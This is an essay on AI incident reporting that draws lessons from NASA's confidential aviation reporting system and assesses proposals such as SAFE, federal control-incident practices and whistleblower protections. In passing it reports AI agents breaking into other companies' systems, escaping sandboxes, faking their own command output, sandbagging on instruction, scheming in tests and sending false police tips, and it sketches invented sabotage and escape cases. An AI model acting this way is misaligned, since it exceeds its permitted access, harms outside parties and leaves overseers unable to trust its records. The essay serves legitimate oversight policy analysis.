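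Whether this helps depends on who decides which events qualify. On 27 June, staff found agents using a forbidden message board during a hacking test and judged that the run could continue. If the same staff also decide whether such an event needs disclosing, they will probably decide that it doesn't. Boeing was similarly free to decide whether to disclose its faulty warning light. A stricter standard would list events that a company must disclose whatever it thinks of them, such as any unauthorised access to the internet. American aircraft operators, for example, must report a flight-control failure even if the plane lands safely.

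### Why a bad test result is harder to notice

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It was not a scheming evaluation, and nobody had planned to measure whether the models would stay within bounds. Registering the test and its main outcome in advance would not have revealed the attack, because no entry would have listed it as an outcome. The public found out because the attack affected another company.

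If OpenAI had given the same agents a simulated copy of Hugging Face, they might have behaved the same way, with hundreds joining the attack. What this showed about the models would have been nearly as alarming. But no other company would have found intruders or had credentials to replace, and the only records would have been on OpenAI's computers. This is normal in scheming evaluations, because testers simulate the victim so that nobody gets hurt.

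OpenAI later based the scope test on the break-in and chose to publish GPT-6 Astra's score of 0%. The public learned of the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results from the press.

A victim also can't supply the numbers needed to interpret a result. Hugging Face could count the attacker's actions, but not the agents that never attacked. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July. The 700 attackers were therefore at most about 3.5% of the total, but 58% of those that used the message board. The 58% figure better shows how agents behaved once they had found the others, while the 3.5% figure better shows how often the whole chain of events occurred. Only OpenAI had the records needed to calculate either.

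The incidents inside OpenAI between May and early July were more like a bad test result than like the break-in. They did little or no visible harm to outsiders, and the people who saw the warning signs worked for the company. Any of those employees could have described the incidents months before the official reports, but would have had to decide whom to tell and weigh the possible consequences for themselves.

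## NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots

Pilots in the United States can report their mistakes to NASA in confidence through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA waives the penalty if they meet certain conditions. The system has run since April 1976. It was created in response to a crash that happened six weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a similar accident.

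### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted from Washington National Airport to Dulles because National had stopped accepting landings. The controller cleared the flight for its approach while it was still 44 nautical miles out. The crew took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet. On the approach chart, that altitude applied only after a point called Round Hill, much nearer the airport. The plane hit a mountainside in northern Virginia at about 1,675 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

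The captain had assumed that a controller watching him on radar would not clear him until the way down was free of obstacles, while the controller had assumed that the crew would keep to the minimum altitudes on the chart. TWA had warned the FAA in July 1970 that pilots and controllers could read such clearances differently and that the confusion could be disastrous. The agency sent controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June.

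In October 1974, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach in the same way, descending to 1,800 feet too early. They landed safely and realised their mistake when they reviewed the chart afterwards. They reported it to their airline, which had promised that year not to punish pilots for such reports or identify them to outsiders. Finlayson and Ims (1983), in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, identify the airline as United. The airline sent its pilots a reminder but saw no need to recommend any changes to the FAA.

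After the October incident, the airline contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would monitor future flights on this approach by radar when they had time. The FAA therefore had some warning, although NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the incident as known only within the company. But no one in aviation was responsible for passing a warning from one airline's pilots to another's. Witnesses at the hearing on the crash also testified that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

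### Why the FAA handed the scheme to NASA

The FAA started its own reporting scheme within five months of the crash. Under the terms in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would not discipline anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The exceptions were accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

Pilots had to send their reports to the FAA, the agency that could punish them. The form asked for a name and signature, and had a box to tick for anonymity "to the extent permitted by law". According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), most aviation organisations opposed the scheme. They believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had helped collect for an earlier study of near collisions.

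The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA hired the research organisation Battelle to do the daily work. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the new system after NASA and the FAA promised to keep the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. As a result, nobody could use the early data to compare one airline or aircraft model with another.

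NASA's system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA's own scheme had failed despite offering similar immunity, probably mainly because of distrust of the FAA. But NASA also made confidentiality automatic, so the change of operator may not explain all of the difference.

In 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond argued that the immunity kept the agency from enforcing its rules. One person's report then protected everybody involved. The president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association called the removal of immunity "a return to ignorance", and Bond settled for a compromise that narrowed it. By 1983, the terms that Finlayson and Ims described were essentially the same as today's.

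Supporters had called the original immunity critical to the system, but pilots kept reporting after it was reduced. According to NASA, intake rose from about 400 reports a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. This does not show that immunity is unimportant, because reporters kept much of it.

### One report from start to finish

The pilot Gabriel Accascina describes one of his own reports in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He had briefly entered a corner of Class B airspace, the tightly controlled airspace around the busiest airports. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, and Accascina thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out.

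Pilots report by filling in a form, which they can send online or by post. The form has an identification strip at the top for the pilot's name and contact details, a section for facts such as the weather and type of flight, and space for the pilot's own account.

NASA stamps each report with the date and time it arrives, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They check first for crimes and accidents, because the promise of confidentiality does not cover either. NASA forwards these reports with the reporter's name attached, sending reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.

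The analysts also look for hazards that need quick attention. If they find one, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, leaving out anything that would identify the reporter. It sends alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "for your information" notices for less urgent ones, but it cannot order anyone to act on either.

One alert in 2023 concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards but could be hard to identify in bad weather, and promised to enlarge and move a painted "X". Another concerned two charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and said the charts should be correct by October.

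Analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for fuller study. An analyst may call the reporter for more details, so NASA doesn't remove the name immediately. Eisenbraun cites 1979 figures showing that analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those.

NASA then returns the stamped identification strip to the pilot as proof of filing on time. It keeps no copy, so it has no list of names that a court could demand or a hacker could steal. The analysts delete any other identifying details from the account, and NASA destroys the original.

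The chosen reports enter a database that anyone can search online. It contains the reporters' accounts in their own words, along with codes that analysts add for searching. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also prints extracts in *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin it has published since 1979, so that pilots can learn from mistakes made at other airlines.

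### The terms of the immunity

Pilots have two protections. The first is a regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, that forbids the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or criminal offences.

The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for instance from radar. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will impose neither a fine nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

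- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in the five years before the incident.
- The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule. If radar had recorded Accascina's plane in the restricted airspace, the FAA could have used the radar data, but not his report, to establish a violation. He could then have produced his strip to avoid the penalty, but the finding would have stood. Under the third condition, it would apparently have made him ineligible for the waiver for any further violation in the next five years, though he could still have filed as many reports as he liked.

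The waiver is also less secure than the ban on using reports, because the FAA set it out in an advisory circular, which explains the agency's policy and, by its own terms, does not have the force of law. Air traffic controllers get this part of the protection from a separate programme.

Only the person who files a report gets the waiver, so a captain's report no longer protects the first officer. An employee's report doesn't protect the company either. If an engineer told NASA about a dangerous design, the manufacturer would still have to report the defect to the FAA, because the circular leaves all existing reporting duties in place. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a separate route for companies. Airlines and other businesses with FAA certificates can seek leniency by disclosing their violations before the agency's inspectors detect them.

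This division makes sense because individuals and companies have different reasons for silence. A pilot who admits an honest mistake risks suspension and gains little personally. A manufacturer that hides a defect may save a great deal of money. If it could escape the consequences by sending NASA a confidential form, it could keep selling the product without the public knowing about the defect.

### Volume and confidentiality

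By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports, and it usually receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026). In February it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the February reports, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and flight attendants 15%. Controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each.

The FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality while NASA had run the system. Finlayson and Ims had reported the same in 1983, after more than 32,000 reports. The claim is plausible because NASA does not keep the identifying information, instead of just promising to guard it. However, the FAA sponsors the system and has an interest in its reputation, and a discreet leak might never come to light. Pilots can also judge the promise of confidentiality by its long record, which a new system would lack.

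This confidentiality limits what can be learned from a report. Once NASA has returned the strip, nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions. Outside researchers can't check an account with the person who wrote it, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify or validate reports.

### Why the reports do not give rates

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and how often people report them. If N incidents happen and people report a fraction p of them, NASA receives N × p reports, but it doesn't know N or p separately.

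Reports rose by 11% between 2022 and 2023, from 95,509 to 106,087. There could have been 11% more incidents, or the number of incidents could have stayed the same while the share that people reported rose, for example, from 40% to about 44%. There were probably also more flights, as air travel recovered from the pandemic. Reports had fallen by 39% in 2020, probably because there were fewer flights rather than because pilots had become more careful.

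NASA called the 2023 increase in reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as quoted in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for smaller operators, received fewer reports in 2025 and also found that encouraging. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* attributes the decline to effective safety measures, but adds that the foundation will watch for "Reporting Fatigue". Either interpretation could be right, but if a rise and a fall both count as good news, we can learn very little about safety from the totals.

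Several reports may also describe the same event. ACSF received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, or about 1.4 per event. NASA's total includes copies of reports that airlines send from their own programmes, so it can rise simply because another airline starts sending them.

The immunity probably influences what people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to file, because the controller may have noticed. A pilot who sees a badly worded chart but breaks no rule has only a general concern for safety as a reason to file. NASA's analysts also decide which reports deserve full study, which further filters the public database. A search that finds 200 reports of one problem and 100 of another therefore doesn't show that the first happens twice as often.

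Pilots at Reagan National Airport reported close passes with helicopters much less often than radar data showed them occurring. In Accascina's case, radar would have shown a plane in the wrong place, but only his account would have shown that a second radio call had covered the vital words. Even one credible report can prove that a hazard exists, and an explanation of the hazard is often more useful than a count of how often it occurs.

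### Airline reporting programmes and flight-data monitoring

Many airlines have their own confidential reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Corporate Compliance Insights explains that a committee of representatives from the FAA, the employer and usually the employees' union reviews each report. If they all accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee over an apparent violation, and the committee typically works out how to correct the problem. If they reject it, the employee could face enforcement action.

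ASAP can deal with a local problem faster than NASA can, because the airline and the regulator are already involved. Employees give up some privacy in exchange, and their protection depends on a committee's vote instead of fixed conditions. NASA's system is also open to people whose employer has no programme, or who would rather not tell their employer.

Flight-data monitoring can detect problems without anyone reporting them. An airline regularly copies the data its planes record on ordinary flights and uses software to search for events such as approaches that are too fast or too steep. The American version is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. Under 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The airline must give the FAA aggregate data and have procedures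 for correcting the problems it finds.

| | NASA's ASRS | ASAP | Flight-data monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Anyone who chooses to report | Employees of a participating company | Recorders on the aircraft |
| Who examines it first | NASA's analysts | A committee of the FAA, the employer and employees' representatives | The airline |
| Who is protected | The person who reports | The employee who reports | The airline and its employees |
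| Main limits | Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents; one finding of violation in five years | Reports that the committee rejects | Criminal or deliberate acts |

Flight-data monitoring is the only one of these three programmes that protects the company itself, and in exchange the company provides data that nobody there selected by hand. It can also give rates, because the airline knows how many flights it monitored. It cannot record what a crew thought they had heard, so airlines need reports as well. The data remain private, so the public cannot compare airlines' rates.

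### Whether the system made flying safer

In the reporting system's first quarter, NASA sent out 130 alert bulletins and received responses to 108 of them. Eisenbraun mentions alerts in 1979 that led to the resurfacing of a slippery runway at a major airport and the correction of charts. These changes can be traced from a report to an alert to the change itself, though nobody can know whether an accident would have happened without them.

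NASA also claims a part in several larger reforms. These include the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight, and crew resource management, which trains crews to work together and speak up about errors. These claims are harder to assess because accident investigators and researchers were working on the same problems. NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents were prevented.

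Opinions of the system in its early years reflect the interests of the people who gave them. When its advisory committee evaluated the system in 1979, it asked pilots' groups and the FAA whether the system had improved safety. The pilots' groups named significant benefits, but the FAA's answers were largely negative. The pilots wanted to keep their immunity, which the FAA wanted to reduce. Finlayson and Ims judged the system successful and inexpensive, and recommended something similar for nuclear power stations. Their study lasted about six months and relied heavily on people who ran or oversaw the system.

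Accident statistics can't settle the matter either. After the TWA crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground, which could explain any later drop in the number of airliners flying into mountains. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, a director of ASRS, credits better aircraft, avionics, air traffic control equipment and ground facilities with vastly improving aviation safety.

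Even a large effect would be hard to detect because airline accidents are rare. Suppose a country averaged two fatal accidents a year and a reporting system prevented one in five. Over ten years, the expected number would fall from 20 to 16. If the system had no effect, there would still be 16 or fewer accidents about 22% of the time.

The better argument for ASRS is that it provides information that radar and wreckage cannot, at a modest cost, and that people evidently trust it enough to keep sending reports. Railways, hospitals and fire services have built their own versions, and several proposals for reporting AI incidents draw on it.

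It is less certain that ASRS would have prevented the crash of Flight 514. The October crew could have reported their mistake to NASA, and analysts would probably have recognised the danger within days. NASA could then have warned the FAA and published the story for pilots at every airline. But TWA and the airline involved in the October incident had already warned the FAA, and NASA could not have forced it to change the procedure. To prevent the crash, the FAA would have had to take a third warning more seriously, or the TWA crew would have had to read about the mistake in the six weeks before they made it.

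## Proposals for a confidential AI incident exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, proposed a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The coalition cited NASA's system as an example to learn from. Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat led work on the draft. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, opened it for comment on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), two weeks after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

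### What SAFE members would report

Organisations would join voluntarily, but members would then have duties. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a member would have to report an incident in which an AI system does any of the following:

- enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

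Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to preserve evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it held.

Axios quotes a rule from the draft that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company that thought its agent was working in a simulation would still have to report. Anthropic was in roughly that position in the summer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told that they were offline.

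The rule about probing a live target is easier to avoid because it applies only once the operator suspects something. The 24-hour deadline for American aircraft manufacturers has the same weakness.

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
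| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

The public report is the step that would benefit outsiders most, but it also has the widest exceptions. In CircleID, the pilot Gabriel Accascina asks whom the safety exceptions would protect, since a company could easily come to treat embarrassment as a danger to the public. He suggests keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and time-limited. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

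SAFE is less like NASA's system than its backers suggest. The Linux Foundation says NASA's system analyses and responds to flight accidents, but NASA's promise of confidentiality doesn't cover accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's model, and compared an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and can record everything it does, to a flight recorder. But NASA's analysts work mainly from pilots' voluntary reports. SAFE's fixed triggers, preserved evidence and preliminary factual report are closer to how American airlines deal with accident investigators, though SAFE would rest on members' agreement instead of law.

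NASA relies on the candor of an individual who made a mistake, whereas SAFE would rely on a company's, probably after its lawyers had read the report. The flight-recorder comparison also holds only if the record is reliable and investigators can get it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held the records, and METR and Redwood found that agents had faked the output of some of their own commands.

SAFE could still help companies learn how agents fail. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that existing channels for reporting software flaws don't suit AI agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent uses access it should not have had. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE could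 turn such reports into shared tests and detection rules.

### Who would run the exchange

SAFE's draft calls for neutral operation, with no single vendor controlling the findings. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the alliance moved from Nvidia's leadership to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. Like NASA, the foundation has no power to fine anyone, but it depends on fees from technology companies. Accascina points out that SAFE has no public institution in NASA's role. He doesn't want governments to have a veto or read confidential reports, but he would give bodies such as the OECD a part in defining incidents and distributing the lessons.

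Membership is a more immediate problem. The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. Without those companies, SAFE would receive reports about their models mainly from victims and customers.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta already have a private agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it covers vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The last category could conceivably include a model's ability to deceive its testers, but the agreement is meant for national security and public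 safety risks, such as weapons and serious cyberattacks. Outsiders don't know how often the companies use it.

In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments. The most important developers had not joined, and the draft had no custodian comparable to NASA and no legal protection for people who report incidents.

### The federal practices of October 2026

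The US government published its own voluntary scheme on 16 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document lists ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order on official language.

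The National Law Review gives the two main definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

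In a control incident the AI system is the source, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by contacting outsiders or making a payment without authority.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The definition therefore leaves out an agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls this a blind spot, because the victim suffers just as much. The exclusion is useful for studying scheming, since it separates what a model does of its own accord from what somebody tricked it into doing.

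After an incident, organisations should:

- notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target;
- meet any legal duty to report;
- voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the NSA's security centre;
- tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The voluntary reports should explain what the agent broke into and why it acted as it did. For investigations, the agencies advise keeping tamper-resistant logs, having people verify the key facts, and cross-checking with models from a different family. Cross-checking would have answered a criticism of METR's Hugging Face investigation, which relied on a model involved in the attack.

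NIST and the NSA do not regulate AI companies, so a company could talk to them more freely than to a body that might fine it. But developers might hesitate to send a candid account of a failure to an intelligence agency, and the practices include nothing like NASA's removal of names before publication.

The National Law Review article, by a lawyer, predicts that courts, insurers and business partners will use the practices to judge whether a company acted reasonably. If so, ignoring the practices could become costly even without a penalty. The article also notes that the practices don't address legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is sensible advice for a client, but it could leave outsiders with less information.

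MeriTalk describes a NIST road map that includes a possible guide to AI malfunctions and unintended actions, as well as work on how organisations share technical evidence. NIST has set no deadlines for any of it.

### What other industries suggest

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wants binding rules. Its 18 September brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, argues that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, victims and developers, although several jurisdictions already required reports. Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. He would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, specify what data developers must preserve, and require developers to plan repairs, which would then be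 checked. To encourage early and candid reports, he suggests piloting safe harbours, which would legally shield companies from some consequences if they disclose incidents.

Incident reports can be used to teach an industry or to punish wrongdoing, but it is hard to do both in one system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and finds that systems with both aims are rare. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them.

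That counts against asking SAFE to do everything, and it also makes Kara's plan harder to carry out. A mandatory regime with penalties would have to offer enough protection to make reports candid without excusing the behaviour it exists to stop. European aviation combines compulsory reporting with protection, but it protects staff rather than companies.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, each for a different group of aviation workers. Its systems receive reports of an estimated 91% of airliner collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply 7% of the total and add detail to another 7% also reported elsewhere.

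AI incidents can involve several parties too. Hugging Face saw the attack on its servers, and outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the true number is above 80. It also estimates that about half reached an outside party. These are one person's counts, but they suggest that many incidents had no witness outside the developer.

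Public databases can't fill that gap. Wei and Heim describe several that collect submissions from volunteers, but they lack company backing and often the details engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, come from civil society and cannot see failed tests inside companies.

### Should companies get immunity?

SAFE offers members no safe harbour. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and argues that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the records a company preserves to help others learn. A company that expected a lawsuit would have good reason to write a bland report or stay out of SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want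 to share. Cybersecurity firms routinely exchange information about attackers, but describing an attack by someone else is less risky than describing one by your own agent.

The argument is strongest for the analysis that a company writes after an incident. A court could probably obtain existing logs whether or not SAFE existed, but without SAFE a company might never write a frank explanation of what went wrong. American aviation law makes a similar distinction between the NTSB's conclusions and its factual reports. NASA's system is a poor precedent for protection from lawsuits, because the FAA's waiver spares a pilot a fine or suspension but does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

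Companies also have different incentives from pilots, since a developer can gain customers and a higher valuation by hiding a dangerous flaw. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, thought it would be hard to persuade legislators to grant AI companies immunity after that summer's disclosures, whose timing the companies had chosen. His examples included Alibaba's ROME agent. A cloud firewall detected the agent's escape, the team at first assumed it was a conventional security incident, and the company reported it only as an anecdote in a much longer paper.

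Flores's main objection was that regulators can't observe AI developers as the FAA can track flights by radar. Pilots file reports with NASA partly because the FAA may already know what they did. He asked what SAFE could offer without that leverage, and Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million in penalties and $5 million in lost business if it became public. Without immunity, reporting costs the full $15 million, so silence is cheaper unless discovery is certain. With immunity, reporting costs $5 million and silence costs $15 million multiplied by the chance of discovery. Reporting pays only if

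chance of discovery > 5 / 15, or one in three.

An extra fine of $85 million for concealment would lower that threshold to 5 / 100, or 5%. Confidentiality would also lower it. If a confidential report cost only $1 million in lost business, the threshold would be 1 in 15, or about 7%, even without the extra fine.

Immunity would therefore encourage reporting most where discovery is likely, for instance when an agent has broken into another company. It is also hardest to justify in such cases, because the victim may deserve compensation. The chance that anyone discovers a bad result in a simulated test may be close to zero, in which case even full immunity would not make reporting worthwhile for the company. A company might report anyway out of principle or concern for its reputation with regulators, but a scheme that relies on those motives does not need to offer immunity.

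A safe harbour could still help if its terms excluded late disclosure. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. A ten-day limit like the one for pilots would probably have excluded both disclosures.

Reporting deadlines are harder to set for incidents that go unnoticed for a long time. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not notice for 72 days. If the deadline ran only from the day of discovery, a company could ignore its logs and still meet it. The rule for pilots is stricter, because their ten days start when they became aware of the violation or should have. A safe harbour for developers would need the same wording, along with a minimum standard for monitoring.

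### Protecting employees who report

A company is a less close counterpart to a pilot than its employees are, such as an engineer who misconfigured a test or a researcher who sees that a model has hidden something and thinks managers are ignoring it. But a pilot mainly fears losing a certificate, whereas these employees face a threat from their employer, which can dismiss them. They need protection from retaliation, especially if the company has decided not to report, and immunity for the company would not provide it.

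Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing out of their study, and SAFE's duties fall on member organisations, so employees have to rely on whistleblower laws, most of which protect people who report something illegal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that this protection was not enough, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Scheming by a model in a test is not illegal, and in most places a company can legally keep the result to itself.

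California went further in SB 53, whose employee protections took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

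The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists. To rely on the second ground, a researcher who found that a model sabotaged 2% of simulated tasks would have to argue that this led to danger on that scale, and would bear the consequences if a court disagreed.

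The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. But the protection depends on a breach, so an employee would need to show that the law required the company to report the result or reduce the risk.

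US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill proposed protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety, as well as violations of the law. Congress did not pass it that year.

None of these laws creates a system like NASA's, which takes a report from a worried pilot, removes the name and publishes the lesson. A custodian could do the same for AI developers' staff, but their anonymity would be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, whereas perhaps five people at a company saw a particular test, so removing the name might not hide who wrote the report. The custodian might have to wait and combine several similar reports before publishing anything.

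### Would a scheming result count?

Consider three invented cases:

- Simulated sabotage: in a test with made-up tools, a model secretly weakens the safety research it was asked to do. Nothing real suffers.
- Escape: during a test, a model enters another company's real system and conceals it.
- Internal sabotage: while doing real research for its developer, a model covertly spoils an experiment, and a colleague notices before anyone relies on the result.

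| | Simulated sabotage | Escape | Internal sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Not a listed incident; perhaps a near miss | Incident | Not a listed incident unless it exposes confidential information; perhaps a near miss |
| Federal practices | Not an incident; arguably a near miss | Incident | Incident, if the action is significant |
| GovAI's recommendations | Depends on how the law defines a near miss | Reportable | Reportable, at least as a near miss |
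| Wei and Heim's framework | Hazard | Near miss or harm, depending on the damage | Near miss |

Wei and Heim's framework helps explain the first column. They describe a progression from a hazard (a flaw in a system) to a situation (the flaw is exposed to the outside world), then a near miss (an event that could have caused harm), and finally an event that causes harm. Only the last two are incidents. A tendency to sabotage that appears in a simulation is a hazard. If the developer then gives the model real work, the hazard becomes a situation, but there is still no event to report.

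SAFE's rule about simulations does not change this, because it covers a company only if it wrongly believed its test was sealed off. California's reporting law goes further and excludes deception that a developer finds in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Under the federal definition, whether a model's behavior in a test counts as a control incident or a near miss depends partly on what the testers told it to do. OpenAI's testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without getting caught, so its deception could not count as either, although it revealed a worrying ability. Sabotage without any such instruction would fit the definition better. Many tests fall between these cases. For example, a prompt may give the model a goal and tell it to pursue that goal above all else, and the company could then reasonably claim that it had instructed whatever the model did.

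Treating every bad result as a near miss would also make report counts misleading. Testers build scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, and the models in the SchemeArena experiments schemed in at least 22% of runs even without added pressure. A developer that ran 400 such scenarios might have to file about 90 reports, while one that ran none would file nothing and look safer. As with pilots' reports to NASA, the total would depend more on who was looking than on how often the problem occurs.

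The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in the federal definition offers a narrower test, because the risk depends on what the developer does next. The same test result creates little risk of a control incident if the developer soon deletes the model, but considerable risk if the model starts unsupervised work. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra's poor test results were a near miss under that definition could depend on whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model after the company shelved its public release. OpenAI has no duty to tell NIST or the NSA in either case.
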